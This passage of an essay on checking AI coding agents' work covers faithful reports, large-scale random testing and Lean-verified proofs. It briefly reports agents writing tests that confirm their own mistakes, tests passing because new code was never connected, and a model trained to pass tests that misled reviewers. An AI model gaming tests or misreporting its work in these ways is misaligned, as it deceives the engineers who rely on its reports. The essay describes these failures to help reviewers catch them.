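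Faithfulness matters more for claims that are hard to check directly. An engineer who reads that 397 of 400 tests pass can rerun the tests, so it doesn't matter how the agent got the number. If the agent writes that the three failures are harmless, the engineer may have to rely on its reasons, and asking the agent later may not reveal the real ones. When Lundqvist asked Opus 5.5 about the added exception, it replied that neither its notes nor the transcript recorded a reason, and then offered a likely explanation. It was helpful that the model admitted it was guessing, because a confident explanation would have had no more evidence behind it.

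### Tests that do not depend on the report

Luu's response to unreliable agents is to test software heavily instead of relying on people to review it. Luu worked at Centaur, a processor design company with about 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 1,000 machines ran tests for them around the clock. Around 80 per cent of the machines generated and ran new tests, while the rest repeated old ones. The company didn't review code by default, yet Luu estimates that it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

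Some arithmetic shows why generating tests at random can work so well. If a bug appears for a fraction p of possible inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

chance of missing the bug = (1 − p)^n

If a bug affects one input in a thousand, ten tests will miss it 99 per cent of the time, but ten thousand tests will miss it less than 0.01 per cent of the time. An agent can write such tests with little effort, and a computer can run them overnight.

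The formula assumes that something can recognize a wrong result, and that the tests cover the situations in which people will use the program. The first assumption is easier to meet for the engineer with the Rust translation, because the old C program supplies the right answers. A computer could generate a million invoices, run both programs on each one and list every difference. The agent's report would not affect the outcome. But if the computer were set to UTC throughout, all the invoices could match despite the time-zone fault.

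Tests are also weaker evidence when the agent controls them. Codex wrote a test that confirmed its own mistake, and Greenblatt's tests passed because the agent hadn't connected the new code. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to pass two simple tests, people wrongly accepted its programs more often. A reviewer can guard against this by choosing some tests independently and confirming that they fail on a version known to be broken. Centaur also needed one or two engineers to sort real failures from false alarms.

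### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports computer checks by Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, that also confirmed it.

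At one second a line, a person would need about 197 days without sleep to look at the whole proof, but nobody had to look at all of it to know it was correct. The certification didn't depend on a readable explanation, though one would help mathematicians learn from the proof. Nor did it depend on whether Claude could faithfully describe how it found the argument.

People still have to check that the computer verified the right statement. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) have a real part of one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If an agent instead proved this only for zeros whose real part is greater than one, Lean would accept the proof. But the theorem would be worthless, because the zeta function has no such zeros, and any statement about all members of an empty set is true. A mathematician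 could catch this by reading the few lines that state the theorem, the definitions they use, and any extra assumptions behind the proof.

Plain writing is valuable for those few lines. The equivalent for the Rust translation is a short statement of what the agent compared, on which inputs and with which settings, so that an engineer could see that every test had used UTC. The engineer would also have to decide whether matching the old program is the right goal. If the C program has always rounded some invoices incorrectly, a perfect translation will make the same mistake, and the two programs will give the same results on all million test invoices.
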